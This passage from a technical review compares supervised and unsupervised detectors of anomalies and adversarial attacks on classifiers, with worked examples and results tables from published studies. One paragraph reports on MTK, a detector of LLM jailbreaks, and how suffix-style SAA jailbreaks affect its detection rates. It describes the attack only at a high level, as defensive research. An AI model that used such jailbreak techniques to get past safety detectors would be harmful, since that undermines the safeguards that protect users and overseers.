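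In practice, too, a plain classifier trained on normal network traffic and one kind of attack ranked two other kinds worse than random scores would. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more attacks while keeping most of its alarms correct. The classifier scored 0.345 on denial-of-service attacks, against 0.431 for random scores, and 0.180 on probing attacks, against 0.197.

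### What a density threshold assumes

An unsupervised detector that flags low-density inputs seems to assume nothing about attacks. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, prove that it is equivalent to a classifier trained against imaginary ones. They draw artificial anomalies from a reference distribution $\mu$ and let $h(x)$ be the density of normal data relative to $\mu$. If normal data make up a share $s$ of the mixture, then

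$$P(\text{normal}\mid x)=\frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x)+1-s}$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $h(x)>(1-s)/s$. To reproduce a density threshold $\rho$, one sets $s=1/(1+\rho)$. A threshold of 0.25, for instance, corresponds to $s=0.8$, or four normal inputs for each artificial anomaly.

Most density methods, including kernel density estimates, implicitly assume that $\mu$ is uniform. They run the same likelihood ratio test as a supervised detector, but with a constant in the numerator, as if attacks were spread evenly over all possible inputs. Steinwart and colleagues point out that the choice of $\mu$ is therefore part of the definition of an anomaly.

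Real attacks are not spread uniformly over all possible inputs. An image drawn that way, with every pixel value picked at random, would almost always be static. Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on how the developer measures the input. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution on clean data, and the developer replaces each value with its percentile. This loses no information, but the clean data are now spread evenly between 0 and 100, so a density threshold can't distinguish an input at the 50th percentile from one at the 99.99th. The unsupervised detector therefore also has a bias, which comes from the developer's choice of features instead of from a sample of attacks.

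### An example with two attacks

Made-up data makes it easiest to see how much either bias harms detection. Suppose clean inputs have two independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. Attack A raises the first feature by 3, attack B raises the second by 3, and both detectors have a false positive rate of 5%.

For a detector trained on A, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_A(x)=\frac{e^{-(x_1-3)^2/2}}{e^{-x_1^2/2}}=e^{3x_1-4.5}$$

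The second feature cancels out, and the detector flags an input if $x_1$ exceeds 1.645. Under attack A, $x_1$ is centred on 3, so the detection rate is $P(Z>-1.355)$, or about 91%, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Attack B doesn't change $x_1$, so the detector catches only 5% of those attacks. As in the blood pressure example, it would also miss almost every attack that *lowers* the first feature by 3.

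The density of clean inputs depends only on their distance from the centre, so the unsupervised detector flags inputs that are too far out. The squared distance of clean inputs follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so a threshold of 5.99 flags 5% of them. With that threshold, the detector catches about 77% of A, and the same share of B and of any other attack that moves inputs by 3, whatever the direction.

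If A makes up a share $w$ of all attacks and B the rest, the supervised detector catches more overall when

$$0.912\,w+0.05\,(1-w)>0.771$$

which requires $w$ to be above about 84%. In this example, then, the overfitting argument is right unless the defender can predict the attack quite reliably.

If we add 98 features that neither attack changes, the supervised detector learns to ignore them and performs exactly as before, provided it has plenty of training data. With few attack examples, it might fit chance patterns in the extra features. The distance detector adds up the squares of all 100 features. For clean inputs, the total averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and an attack raises the average by only 9. The threshold has to be about 124, so most attacks stay below it.

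| | Trained on A | Distance, 2 features | Distance, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of A | 91% | 77% | 16% |
| Detection of B | 5% | 77% | 16% |
| Share of A above which training on A pays | – | 84% | 13% |

With 100 features, the supervised detector outperforms the one trained without attack examples once A makes up about 13% of attacks. The supervised detector is as overfitted as before, but the other detector now performs much worse.

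Real attacks may also resemble each other more than A and B do. Suppose that a new attack of the same size shifts inputs at an angle $\theta$ to A. The detector trained on A then measures a shift of $3\cos\theta$. At 45 degrees, it catches 68% of these attacks. Its detection rate equals the distance detector's at about 37 degrees with two features and at about 78 degrees with 100. But in 100 dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and a random one would fall within 78 degrees of A only about 2% of the time. In this setting, training on A helps against new attacks only if they resemble A for a reason, such as exploiting the same weakness in the model.

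### Attacks that look normal to the detector

The distance detector treats all directions alike, but it can still miss attacks. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for every score, there are attack distributions that it detects no better than chance, even if the detector has access to the exact clean distribution. This is because a score reduces each input to one number, so an attacker can change the inputs in other ways while keeping the distribution of that number the same as on clean data.

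One of their examples uses the same two-dimensional clean data. The attacker moves a clean point $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(z,z)$, where $z^2=(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$. The attacked points all lie on the diagonal, which is very unusual, but each is as far from the centre as before. So at a false positive rate of 5%, the distance detector catches exactly 5% of them.

A different score, $|x_1-x_2|$, catches all of these attacks at the same false positive rate. It is zero for every attacked point and below about 0.09 for only 5% of clean points, so the detector can flag anything below that threshold. But this rule catches only about 0.5% of attack A's points. The proof also covers scores based on likelihood ratios, so a detector trained on attacks still has blind spots, though in different places.

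Detectors that flag low-density inputs have a more obvious weakness. If an attack moves inputs to where clean data are densest, these detectors will flag fewer attacks than clean inputs. Detectors that use other scores can still catch some of these attacks, as the diagonal shows, but Zhang and colleagues point out that no detector can perfectly separate attacks from clean inputs where the two overlap.

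In practice, the detector has to estimate the clean density. Deep generative models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, can assign higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10, however many samples they took.

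They show with a small calculation how little error this takes. Suppose there are a million possible clean images, all equally likely, and 10,000 other images that should never occur. A model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to those 10,000. Each of them then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million for each clean image. The average log-likelihood of clean images falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. A developer who tests the model on held-out clean data would probably not notice this drop, but testing it on a handful of the impossible images would reveal the error immediately.

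### Measuring the gap

Ye and colleagues measured how labelled anomalies affect real detectors. They define a detector's scoring bias as its shortfall from the best detection rate its class of models could achieve at the same false positive rate. Subtracting the shortfalls of two detectors cancels the unknown best rate and leaves the relative scoring bias. This is the gap $\Delta$ from the first section, and it is positive if the labelled anomalies helped.

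Ye and colleagues compared detectors trained only on normal data with closely matched versions that also trained on labelled anomalies. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data close to a fixed point and scores each input by its distance from that point. Deep SAD does the same but also penalises labelled anomalies that land near the point. They also tested HSC, another supervised version of Deep SVDD, and an autoencoder with two supervised versions. For each test they picked one class of data as normal, one as the training anomaly and the rest as unseen anomalies. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. The data were small images of clothing, satellite images of soil and recordings of radio signals.

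The radio data are the closest to a security setting, because the anomalies are misuses of a mobile phone network's spectrum. Two of the attacks are narrowband and two are wideband, and only one of the wideband attacks has an obstacle in the signal's path. The table gives detection rates for Deep SVDD, which trained on 20,000 normal recordings, and for Deep SAD, which also trained on 2,000 recordings of one attack.

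| Attack in the test | Clean data only | Also trained on narrowband 1 | Also trained on wideband, clear path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband 1 | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband 2 | 2% | 93% | 3% |
| Wideband, obstructed | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, clear path | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Training on the first narrowband attack made the detector excellent at catching both narrowband attacks, which the version trained on clean data had almost entirely missed. But it lowered the detector's score by 61 points on one wideband attack and 49 on the other. The supervised autoencoders also did worse on the wideband attacks.

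Adding narrowband examples to the training data lowered the average detection rate on the three unseen attacks from 67% to 60%, but raised the average across all four attacks from 51% to 70%. Including them therefore makes sense for a defender who expects an even mix of attacks, but not for one who expects mostly wideband attacks.

Ye and colleagues sort their experiments into three scenarios by how similar the training anomalies are to the normal data. In the first, they are similar, as with the first narrowband attack, and the same pattern appears in the clothing data. With tops as the normal class and shirts as the training anomaly, detection of shirts rose from 9% to 71%, of pullovers from 13% to 90% and of coats from 14% to 92%. But detection of boots fell from 92% to 29%, of sneakers from 55% to 12% and of trousers from 32% to 7%. The average over all eight unseen kinds of clothing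 hardly changed, from 38% to 40%.

In the second scenario, the training anomalies looked quite different from the normal data, and training on them did little harm. After training on sneakers, Deep SAD caught 99% of sandals, up from 30%, and 80% of bags, up from 49%. Its results on trousers, dresses, pullovers and coats stayed within a percentage point of the clean-data version. Some results did get worse, such as HSC's detection of trousers, which dropped from 32% to 11%.

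The third scenario mixes the two kinds, half shirts and half sneakers, and detection improved for almost everything. Trousers, which resemble neither, were again the exception, with their detection rate falling from 32% to 5%. A broader sample of attacks therefore reduces the bias, but detection can still get worse for attacks unlike any in the sample. The section on learning from attacks without overfitting covers other remedies.

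Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data change the scoring function more than distant ones do. The way these detectors train makes this plausible. For the supervised autoencoder, the penalty on a labelled anomaly is one divided by its reconstruction error. An anomaly with an error of 10 adds a penalty of only 0.1, so the network barely has to change, while one with an error of 0.5 adds a penalty of 2 and forces a change. Training on an anomaly that the detector already catches therefore teaches it little, but also does little damage to what it has already learned. The ordinary classifier in the two-attack example still ignores the second feature however far attack A moves the first, because nothing else in its training keeps clean data in a compact region.

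They also prove a theorem, but it concerns how accurately one can measure the gap, not whether the gap is positive. To estimate $\Delta$ to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have a number of examples that grows as

$$\frac{1}{r^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $r$ is the share of anomalies among them. Halving the error takes four times as much data. The full formula is very cautious: for an error of 5 points, with 95% confidence and one anomaly in ten examples, it asks for more than 5 million. In their simulations, the estimates settled down with far fewer. More importantly, the anomalies in this sample must come from the attack in question. A defender cannot use the theorem to find out how a detector will do on an attack that nobody has collected.

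### How much depends on the learner

Two detectors trained on the same anomalies can overfit to very different degrees. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tabular data by gradually replacing the known types of anomaly in the test with unknown ones. When the known types were far from normal and the unknown ones close to it, specialised anomaly detectors such as DevNet performed best at first, but their performance dropped sharply as the share of unknown types grew. Performance dropped less for general-purpose methods given the same labels, including CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables.

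A plot of the scores on one dataset suggests why. DevNet learned narrow regions around the known anomalies and gave scores near zero to new anomalies just outside them. LimiX, another pretrained network, learned boundaries that included both the known and the new anomalies.

Detectors that model only normal data performed steadily throughout, as the overfitting argument predicts, but at a lower level. One of them, GANomaly, improved as the share of unknown anomalies grew, when those anomalies were far from normal data and the known ones were close to it. This is because distant anomalies are easy to detect with a model of normal data.

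The collapse after training on distant anomalies need not contradict Ye and colleagues, who found such anomalies mostly harmless. A detector can do badly on unseen anomalies even when the ones in its training data did no harm. In the clothing data, Deep SAD caught only 13% of pullovers after training on sneakers, but Deep SVDD caught the same share after training without anomalies. Training on easy anomalies doesn't teach a detector to find hard ones, and training only on clean data may not either.

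Whether training on attacks makes a detector worse depends on the data as well as the learner. *IMPACT* (2026), a detector for time series, trains on up to 20 labelled anomalies of a single class. Adding more of these anomalies made it worse at finding unseen classes on two datasets, but kept improving it on two larger and more complex ones.

Tehabsim and colleagues ran a controlled version of this experiment on MTK, the jailbreak detector. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half openly malicious, rather than training a classifier on jailbreaks. It checks which reference prompts are nearest at each layer of the language model and looks for unusual patterns. They replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with ones in the style of SAA, a jailbreak that appends a suffix to the request. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious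 prompts. They reset the threshold each time for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Language model | SAA, control | SAA, with SAA-style prompts | Other 11 jailbreaks, control | Other 11, with SAA-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |
| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, training on the examples raised detection of SAA to 100% but lowered detection of the other jailbreaks by six or seven points. If all twelve jailbreaks, including SAA, were equally common, average detection would still rise from about 72% to 75% on Llama-3 and from 51% to 53% on Vicuna. On Llama-2, detection of SAA improved without lowering detection of the others. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell slightly and detection of the others collapsed.

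## How well do supervised image detectors handle attacks they were not trained on?

Supervised image detectors usually do worse on attacks they were not trained on, but stay well above chance. Researchers test this by training a detector on one attack and trying it on others. In some of these tests the detector drops to chance, and in a few it rates attacked images as cleaner than clean ones. The usual objection that supervised detectors catch only the attacks they trained on is therefore too strong as a general rule, but the failures are hard to predict from the names of the attacks.

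### The first cross-attack tests

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to an ordinary image classifier. The detector takes the activations from one of the classifier's inner layers and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. The researchers first trained the classifier and froze its weights. They then made an attacked copy of every training image and trained the detector to tell the originals from the copies. Half of the examples are attacks, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

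One experiment used photographs from ten ImageNet classes and five attacks: FGSM, and the L∞ and L2 versions of both BIM and DeepFool. The L∞ versions measure a perturbation by the largest change to any pixel value, and the L2 versions by its overall size. In the table, each column is a detector trained on one attack, and each row is an attack used in the test.

| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | Trained on BIM, L∞ | Trained on BIM, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L2 | Trained on DeepFool, L∞ |
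|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 88% | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| BIM, L∞ | 84% | 87% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| BIM, L2 | 66% | 74% | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 61% | 66% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 80% | 83% | 69% | 83% | 91% |

The results for the detector trained on FGSM largely fit the objection, with 89% on FGSM and 61% on L2 DeepFool. But the detector trained on L∞ DeepFool scores at least 81% on every attack. On L∞ BIM, it scores two points higher than the detector trained on that attack, though this could be due to chance because there were only 500 clean test images.

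Transfer is also asymmetric. A detector trained on L2 DeepFool scores 84% on FGSM, while one trained on FGSM scores 61% on L2 DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. A strong attack here is one that fools the classifier and is hard to detect.

They explain the similarity effect geometrically. An attack moves an image away from the natural images and towards a nearby class boundary, and a detector can learn to recognise movement in those directions. Many perturbations can do this, so whether the detector generalises to a new attack depends on whether different attacks produce similar ones. If they do, the new attack's perturbation is at a small angle to the training attack's, as in the earlier example with two attacks.

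Their results on CIFAR-10 fit the rule less well. As expected, detectors trained on BIM did well on FGSM but not the other way round. But detectors trained on DeepFool, one of the strongest attacks, transferred poorly, while those trained on BIM did fairly well on DeepFool. This may be because the team attached the DeepFool detectors to a later layer of the CIFAR-10 classifier than the others, since that layer was best for detecting DeepFool. On ImageNet, the team attached all the detectors to the same layer.

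A later result suggests that DeepFool itself wasn't the problem. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a detector on DeepFool attacks on CIFAR-10 images and tested it on eleven attack settings, including DeepFool. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.993, with a low of 0.961. It uses five layers of the classifier instead of one, turning each layer's activations into a "word" and classifying the resulting five-word sentence with a network designed for text.

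### A wrong threshold can look like a failure to generalise

Metzen's figures are accuracies, which depend on both the threshold and how the detector ranks the images. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution on clean images, a subtle attack raises it by 1.5 and a crude attack raises it by 4. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the most accurate threshold is halfway between the clean and attacked averages, at 0.75 for the subtle attack and 2 for the crude one.

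| | Threshold | Accuracy on subtle attack | Accuracy on crude attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on subtle attack | 0.75 | 77% | 89% |
| Trained on crude attack | 2 | 64% | 98% |

The apparent asymmetric transfer from strong to weak comes from the detectors' thresholds. Both detectors use the same feature and rank every image in the same order, so each has an AUROC of 0.86 on the subtle attack and 0.998 on the crude one, whichever attack it was trained on. If the developer instead set both thresholds on clean images for a false positive rate of 5%, the two detectors would be identical.

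Metzen and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the size of a single attack. Detectors trained on small perturbations worked on larger ones, but not the reverse. In one exception, a detector trained on the smallest L2 version of BIM never did better than chance, but one trained on perturbations three times as large detected the small ones with 78% accuracy. The small perturbations were evidently detectable, and the team attributes the first detector's failure to its training getting stuck.

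*FeatureLens* (2025) reports both accuracy and AUROC, which helps separate poor ranking from a poorly chosen threshold. Its detector computes 51 statistics from the image alone, such as how much of the image's energy lies in high frequencies, and gives them to a simple classifier. One such classifier, a small neural network trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack, was only 86% accurate on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. But its AUROC was 0.992, compared with 0.999 after training on DAmageNet itself. The detector still ranked nearly all the attacks above the clean images, so a better threshold would probably recover most of the lost accuracy. Studies that report only accuracy can therefore make a supervised detector look more overfitted than it is.

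### When training teaches the wrong direction

Changing the threshold can't fix a detector that ranks attacked and clean images poorly. Lee and colleagues tested how well rankings hold up on new attacks by fitting three detectors on FGSM alone and measuring their AUROC on BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. One detector uses their own Mahalanobis distances, another uses LID, and the third combines a kernel density estimate with the classifier's confidence in its top class. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10. The first number in each cell comes from training on the attack in that row, and the second from training on FGSM.

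| Attack | Density and confidence | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.82 → 0.16 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.78 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.56 → 0.56 | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.96 → 0.94 |

The Mahalanobis detector usually transferred well to unseen attacks. Its AUROC fell by less than 0.02 in 14 of 18 comparisons, which covered two classifiers, three datasets and three attacks. The largest drop was from 0.96 to 0.72, for DeepFool on photographs of house numbers. Having few weights fitted to attacks may help the detector transfer. However, LID is fitted in much the same way, and its AUROC on BIM fell from 0.97 to 0.56 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

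The density and confidence detector did badly on BIM after training on FGSM, even though BIM is an iterated version of FGSM. With a different classifier, DenseNet, the AUROC fell even further, from 0.968 after training on BIM to 0.031 after training on FGSM. The detector therefore rated the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one in 97% of pairs. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.969, as good as after training on BIM. The features still separated BIM from clean images very well, but the detector trained on FGSM ranked the two in the wrong order.

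The likely cause is that the two attacks can have opposite effects on the classifier's confidence, even though their algorithms are similar. A single FGSM step often leaves the classifier with low confidence, so the detector learns to treat low confidence as a sign of attack, but BIM can make the classifier unusually confident.

Wang and colleagues also found AUROCs below chance when they trained and tested on every pair of their eleven attack settings. These are some of their results for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet classifier:

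| Trained on | Tested on DeepFool | Tested on PGD | Tested on AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| PGD | 0.88 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| AutoAttack | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

DeepFool makes smaller changes than AutoAttack and is harder to detect, so the 0.35 is the opposite of what we would expect if detectors transfer from strong attacks to weak ones. The same detector design trained on DeepFool reached 0.999 on AutoAttack for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 with this classifier, training on PGD was the safest choice, giving an AUROC of at least 0.84 in every setting.

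How well a detector handles a new attack also depends on the classifier it protects. On CIFAR-100, a detector trained on FGSM attacks with a large perturbation had an AUROC of 0.99 on one AutoAttack setting when it protected a ResNet, but 0.33 when it protected Inception-V3. The attacks, images and detector design were the same. A developer therefore can't tell from published results for one classifier whether training on one attack will protect a different classifier from another attack.

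### The same training with different features

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, compared detectors that differ only in their features. Their own detector uses the size of the correction that each block of a residual network adds to an image's representation, and the angle between that correction and a fixed vector. The idea is that an attacked image starts close to images of one class and ends among those of another, so some of the corrections must be unusual. Another detector uses natural scene statistics, which describe regularities in the pixels of ordinary photographs.

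Both detectors feed their features to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 for detectors trained on the attack in each row and for detectors trained on FGSM, the simplest and fastest attack in the study. The HopSkipJump attack only queries the model and doesn't need its weights.

| Attack | Path features, trained on it | Path features, trained on FGSM | Pixel statistics, trained on it | Pixel statistics, trained on FGSM |
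|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 98% | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| AutoAttack | 89% | 85% | 89% | 52% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 91% | 100% | 51% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98% | 93% | 94% | 51% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 93% | 100% | 52% |

Detectors trained on DeepFool do equally well with path features or pixel statistics. When trained on FGSM, a detector using path features keeps most of its accuracy on DeepFool, but one using pixel statistics drops from 95% on FGSM to 51% on DeepFool. Given these scores, the pixel-statistics detector flagged at most about 11% of the clean images and caught at most about 14% of the DeepFool attacks.

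This is the overfitting that critics of supervised detection describe, and tests on attacks seen in training did not reveal it. The pixel detector scored 92% on an automatic version of PGD, one of the components of AutoAttack, but 52% on AutoAttack as a whole. Path features can also overfit. On CIFAR-100, their accuracy on Carlini-Wagner fell from 97% to 78% after training on FGSM.

### How new are the "unseen" attacks?

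Many of the best results come from tests in which the unseen attacks are variants of the one used in training. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, to detect attacks on photographs of faces. The detector trains on labelled attacks, although the paper describes the approach as anomaly detection. The paper reports an average accuracy of 99.80% on other gradient-based attacks after training on FGSM.

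That average seems to leave out the two hardest attacks. The average over all seven unseen attacks is 98.8%. Five of the seven (BIM, PGD, RFGSM, MIFGSM and DIFGSM) are closely related to FGSM, and the detector scored at least 99.5% on each. It scored 98.4% on TIFGSM, which is designed to transfer better to other models, and 94.5% on TIPIM, which makes masks that hide a face's identity from recognition systems.

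On TIPIM, the macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the clean and attacked classes, was only 84.4%, mostly because of the mix of clean and attacked images in the test set. The reported accuracies and F1 scores are consistent with about 7% of the images being clean. In that case, out of every 100 images, the detector misses about 5.5 of the 93 attacks and passes about 12.5 images as clean, of which only seven are. The F1 score for the clean class is therefore 72%, even though the detector catches 94% of the attacks. The accuracy overstates the detector's performance, because a program that flagged every image would score 93%.

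*Provable Adversarial Detection* tests a detector on attacks that differ a little more from the ones it was trained on. The detector was trained on FGSM and PGD, and it caught between 93% and 100% of the examples from Carlini-Wagner and three other attacks, depending on the attack and the protected model. However, some of its false positive rates were high. In a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 11% of its alarms were false, so it must have flagged about 12% of the clean images.

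An attack that bends the image is a better test of how a detector handles unfamiliar attacks, because it moves pixels instead of adding a small amount to each. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes one called Flow. Its detector measures how strongly an image matches a set of text prompts, how consistent related prompts are with each other, and how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network trained on PGD classifies the resulting 43 numbers.

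Across three datasets and three models, the AUROC on Flow was between 0.90 and 0.97, compared with at least 0.99 after training on Flow. The detector therefore generalises to a different kind of manipulation, although Flow is not as different from PGD as it looks, since both follow gradients of the same classification objective. Detection was sometimes better on Flow than on MI-FGSM, which is much more closely related to PGD. If the detector measures how an attack changes the image's apparent meaning, two attacks with the same goal can produce similar measurements even when their methods differ.

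A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 still matters in practice. If clean and attacked scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the detection rate at a false positive rate of 5% would fall from 95% to 57%.

Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, used the most varied set of attacks among these studies: L2 and L∞ versions of PGD, Carlini-Wagner, two attacks that limit how different the image looks to a person, a spatial warp, a recolouring attack and one that alters the image's JPEG compression. Their detector is a linear classifier that uses image representations from a network trained without labels. When trained on 100 examples of a single attack, it averaged 64.7% accuracy on the other attacks.

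That is not far above chance, but the attacks being new to the detector explains only part of the shortfall. With 25 examples of each of the eight attacks in training, the same design reached 74.3% on new images attacked in the same ways. With 20 examples of each of seven attacks, it averaged 71.1% on the eighth. Leaving an attack out of training lowered the score by about three points at most, as long as the training set was varied. Variety also helped more than quantity. Training on five examples of each of seven attacks gave 66.5%, better than training on 100 examples of one attack.

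Accuracy differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. A detector trained only on the JPEG attack performed at chance on the others (50.2%), but one trained on the other seven attacks detected the JPEG attack with 79.4% accuracy. A detector trained on every attack except Carlini-Wagner, including the warp and the recolouring, reached only 51.1% on Carlini-Wagner. Moayeri and Feizi used large perturbations for the other seven attacks, whereas Carlini-Wagner is designed to keep its changes small, so the detector may not have learned to detect such small ones.

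## Which kind does better when both face the same attacks?

In a benchmark of eight image detectors, the one that caught the most white-box attacks had trained only on clean images, although two of the supervised detectors had trained on the same attacks used in the test. But the eight detectors use different features, so the result doesn't show that leaving attacks out of training helps. In tests that keep the feature the same, training on attacks usually produces the better detector, and in one of those tests that advantage was larger on a new attack.

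### Eight detectors on the same images

Aldahdooh and colleagues retested eight published detectors on four image datasets in a single software environment. The attackers knew nothing about the detectors. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, averaged over 18 white-box attack settings.

| Detector | Training data | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | Clean images | 78.7% | 10.1% |
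| LID | Clean images and the attack in the test | 67.1% | 10.0% |
| SFAD | Clean images | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| NSS | Clean images and PGD | 47.9% | 6.6% |
| KD+BU | Clean images and the attack in the test | 46.3% | 3.9% |
| Feature squeezing | Clean images | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| DNR | Clean images | 27.2% | 10.0% |
| MagNet | Clean images | 10.1% | 0.8% |

KD+BU combines a kernel density estimate with a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, and NSS uses pixel statistics. DNR and SFAD attach extra classifiers to the network's layers and reject an image if those classifiers classify it with low confidence.

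For each attack, the team trained new copies of LID and KD+BU on that attack, using 70% of the test images, and tested them on the rest. Overfitting to one attack therefore didn't hurt these two detectors, yet NIC still caught more, even though the team hadn't tuned its settings because of the computing time required. NSS was trained only on PGD, so most of its test attacks were new to it. It caught at least 88% of FGSM attacks, but only 5% to 14% of the PGD attacks that limit the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel.

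The type of training explains little of the variation in the table. The three supervised detectors average 54% and the five unsupervised ones 42%, yet the best detector is unsupervised, and so are the two worst. MagNet did particularly badly, flagging a smaller share of the attacks than of the clean images in 14 of the 18 settings. The team aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, so a looser threshold might have helped a little. They also tested only MagNet's detectors, without the rebuilding step meant to remove small perturbations.

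The averages also hide large differences in false positives. LID's rate ranged from 0% to 25% depending on the attack it had trained on. When trained on the weakest PGD attack, it flagged nothing, attacked or clean. Still, NIC caught more attacks than LID with fewer false positives in seven of the 18 settings, and LID did better on both measures in four. In these 11 settings, the better detector would stay ahead if its threshold were loosened to match the other's false positive rate. In the other seven, the detector that caught more attacks also had more false positives, so the published rates don't show which is better.

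NIC wins only on versions of PGD and Carlini-Wagner, while LID wins on FGSM and on JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of attacks, and 13 of the 18 settings are versions of FGSM, BIM or PGD. On the other five, SFAD averages 73%, NIC 69% and LID 64%.

The order changes again for black-box attacks, where the attacker doesn't know how the classifier works inside. Aldahdooh and colleagues used four of these, including HopSkipJump and one that shifts and rotates the image. On CIFAR-10, LID was again trained on each attack, and its average detection rate rose to 89%, while NIC's fell to 58%. LID's false positive rate was 7%, against 10% for NIC. SFAD had the highest detection rate, at 93%, with a false positive rate of 11%. On photographs of house numbers, NIC detected 80% of attacks, LID 68%, and SFAD 95%.

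### A perfect score

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Aldahdooh and colleagues report that NIC detected 100% of the attacks in all 21 settings, which ranged from changing a few pixels to rotating the image by up to 30 degrees. The next best detector, LID, detected an average of 46% of the white-box attacks. NIC's false positive rate was again 10.1%.

A result this uniform needs checking, and the settings suggest a possible explanation. NIC uses one-class SVMs, which usually measure the similarity between a new image and a stored one as

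$$k(z,z')=e^{-\gamma\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}$$

For its models of individual layers, the team set $\gamma=1$ and used up to 5,000 numbers per image. If two images differ by just 0.1 in each of 5,000 numbers, their squared distance is 50 and their similarity is $e^{-50}$, or practically zero. An image that wasn't in the training data could then have almost no similarity to any training image, whether or not someone had attacked it.

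In that case, NIC would also flag nearly every new clean image. The reported 10% would have to come from images NIC had trained on, for which another setting caps the share of outliers at 10%. This is only a guess, but testing NIC on new clean images would quickly settle it. The same problem can't have occurred on CIFAR-10, where NIC failed to flag more than half of the weaker FGSM attacks, so its lead there is more credible than its perfect score on Tiny ImageNet.

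### Keeping the feature the same

Cheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with three features: LID, Mahalanobis distance and their own HEAD. For the supervised version, they trained a small neural network on each of eight attacks and tested it on the same attack. The unsupervised version used one detector for all eight. Supervised training did better with every feature, though the difference was much smaller with HEAD.

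The difference is small partly because HEAD already had an average AUROC of 0.949 without attack examples, so supervised training could add at most 0.051. LID started from 0.721 and could gain up to 0.279. The unsupervised HEAD detector scored at least 0.999 on PGD, FGSM and BIM, but had more room to improve on DeepFool (0.846) and on an attack that changes a single pixel (0.825).

The choice of feature also made a large difference. Among detectors trained on clean images, the best one using LID scored 0.72, the best using Mahalanobis distance scored 0.86, and the best using HEAD scored 0.95. On CIFAR-100, HEAD reached 0.90, against 0.79 for the best alternative. A defender without attack examples may therefore gain more from switching to a better feature than from collecting attacks to train a detector that uses a poor one.

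These supervised detectors were trained on the attacks used in the test, so the comparison doesn't address the overfitting argument. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) comes closer to addressing it, with a test on adversarial patches. A patch is a printed pattern, such as a sticker, that an attacker places in a scene to mislead a vision system. Unlike most of the attacks above, it changes a small area a lot.

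SpaNN keeps only the locations in the first layer of the model under attack where activity exceeds a given fraction of the maximum, and repeats this for 20 fractions. As the fraction rises, the remaining locations form clusters whose number and spread change differently in patched images than in clean ones. A small neural network uses these changes to classify each image as patched or clean.

The ordinary version of this network trains on clean and patched images. For the unsupervised version, Byrd Victorica and colleagues kept the features and the network but replaced the patched images with random numbers labelled as attacks. These synthetic anomalies require no knowledge of patches.

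They tested both versions on systems that find people and objects in photographs. One test used the kind of patch that the supervised version had trained on, and the other used a new, more natural-looking patch made with an image generator. The table gives the accuracy on equal numbers of clean and patched images. The supervised version's accuracy on the new patch combines results published separately for patches that fooled the system and patches that didn't.

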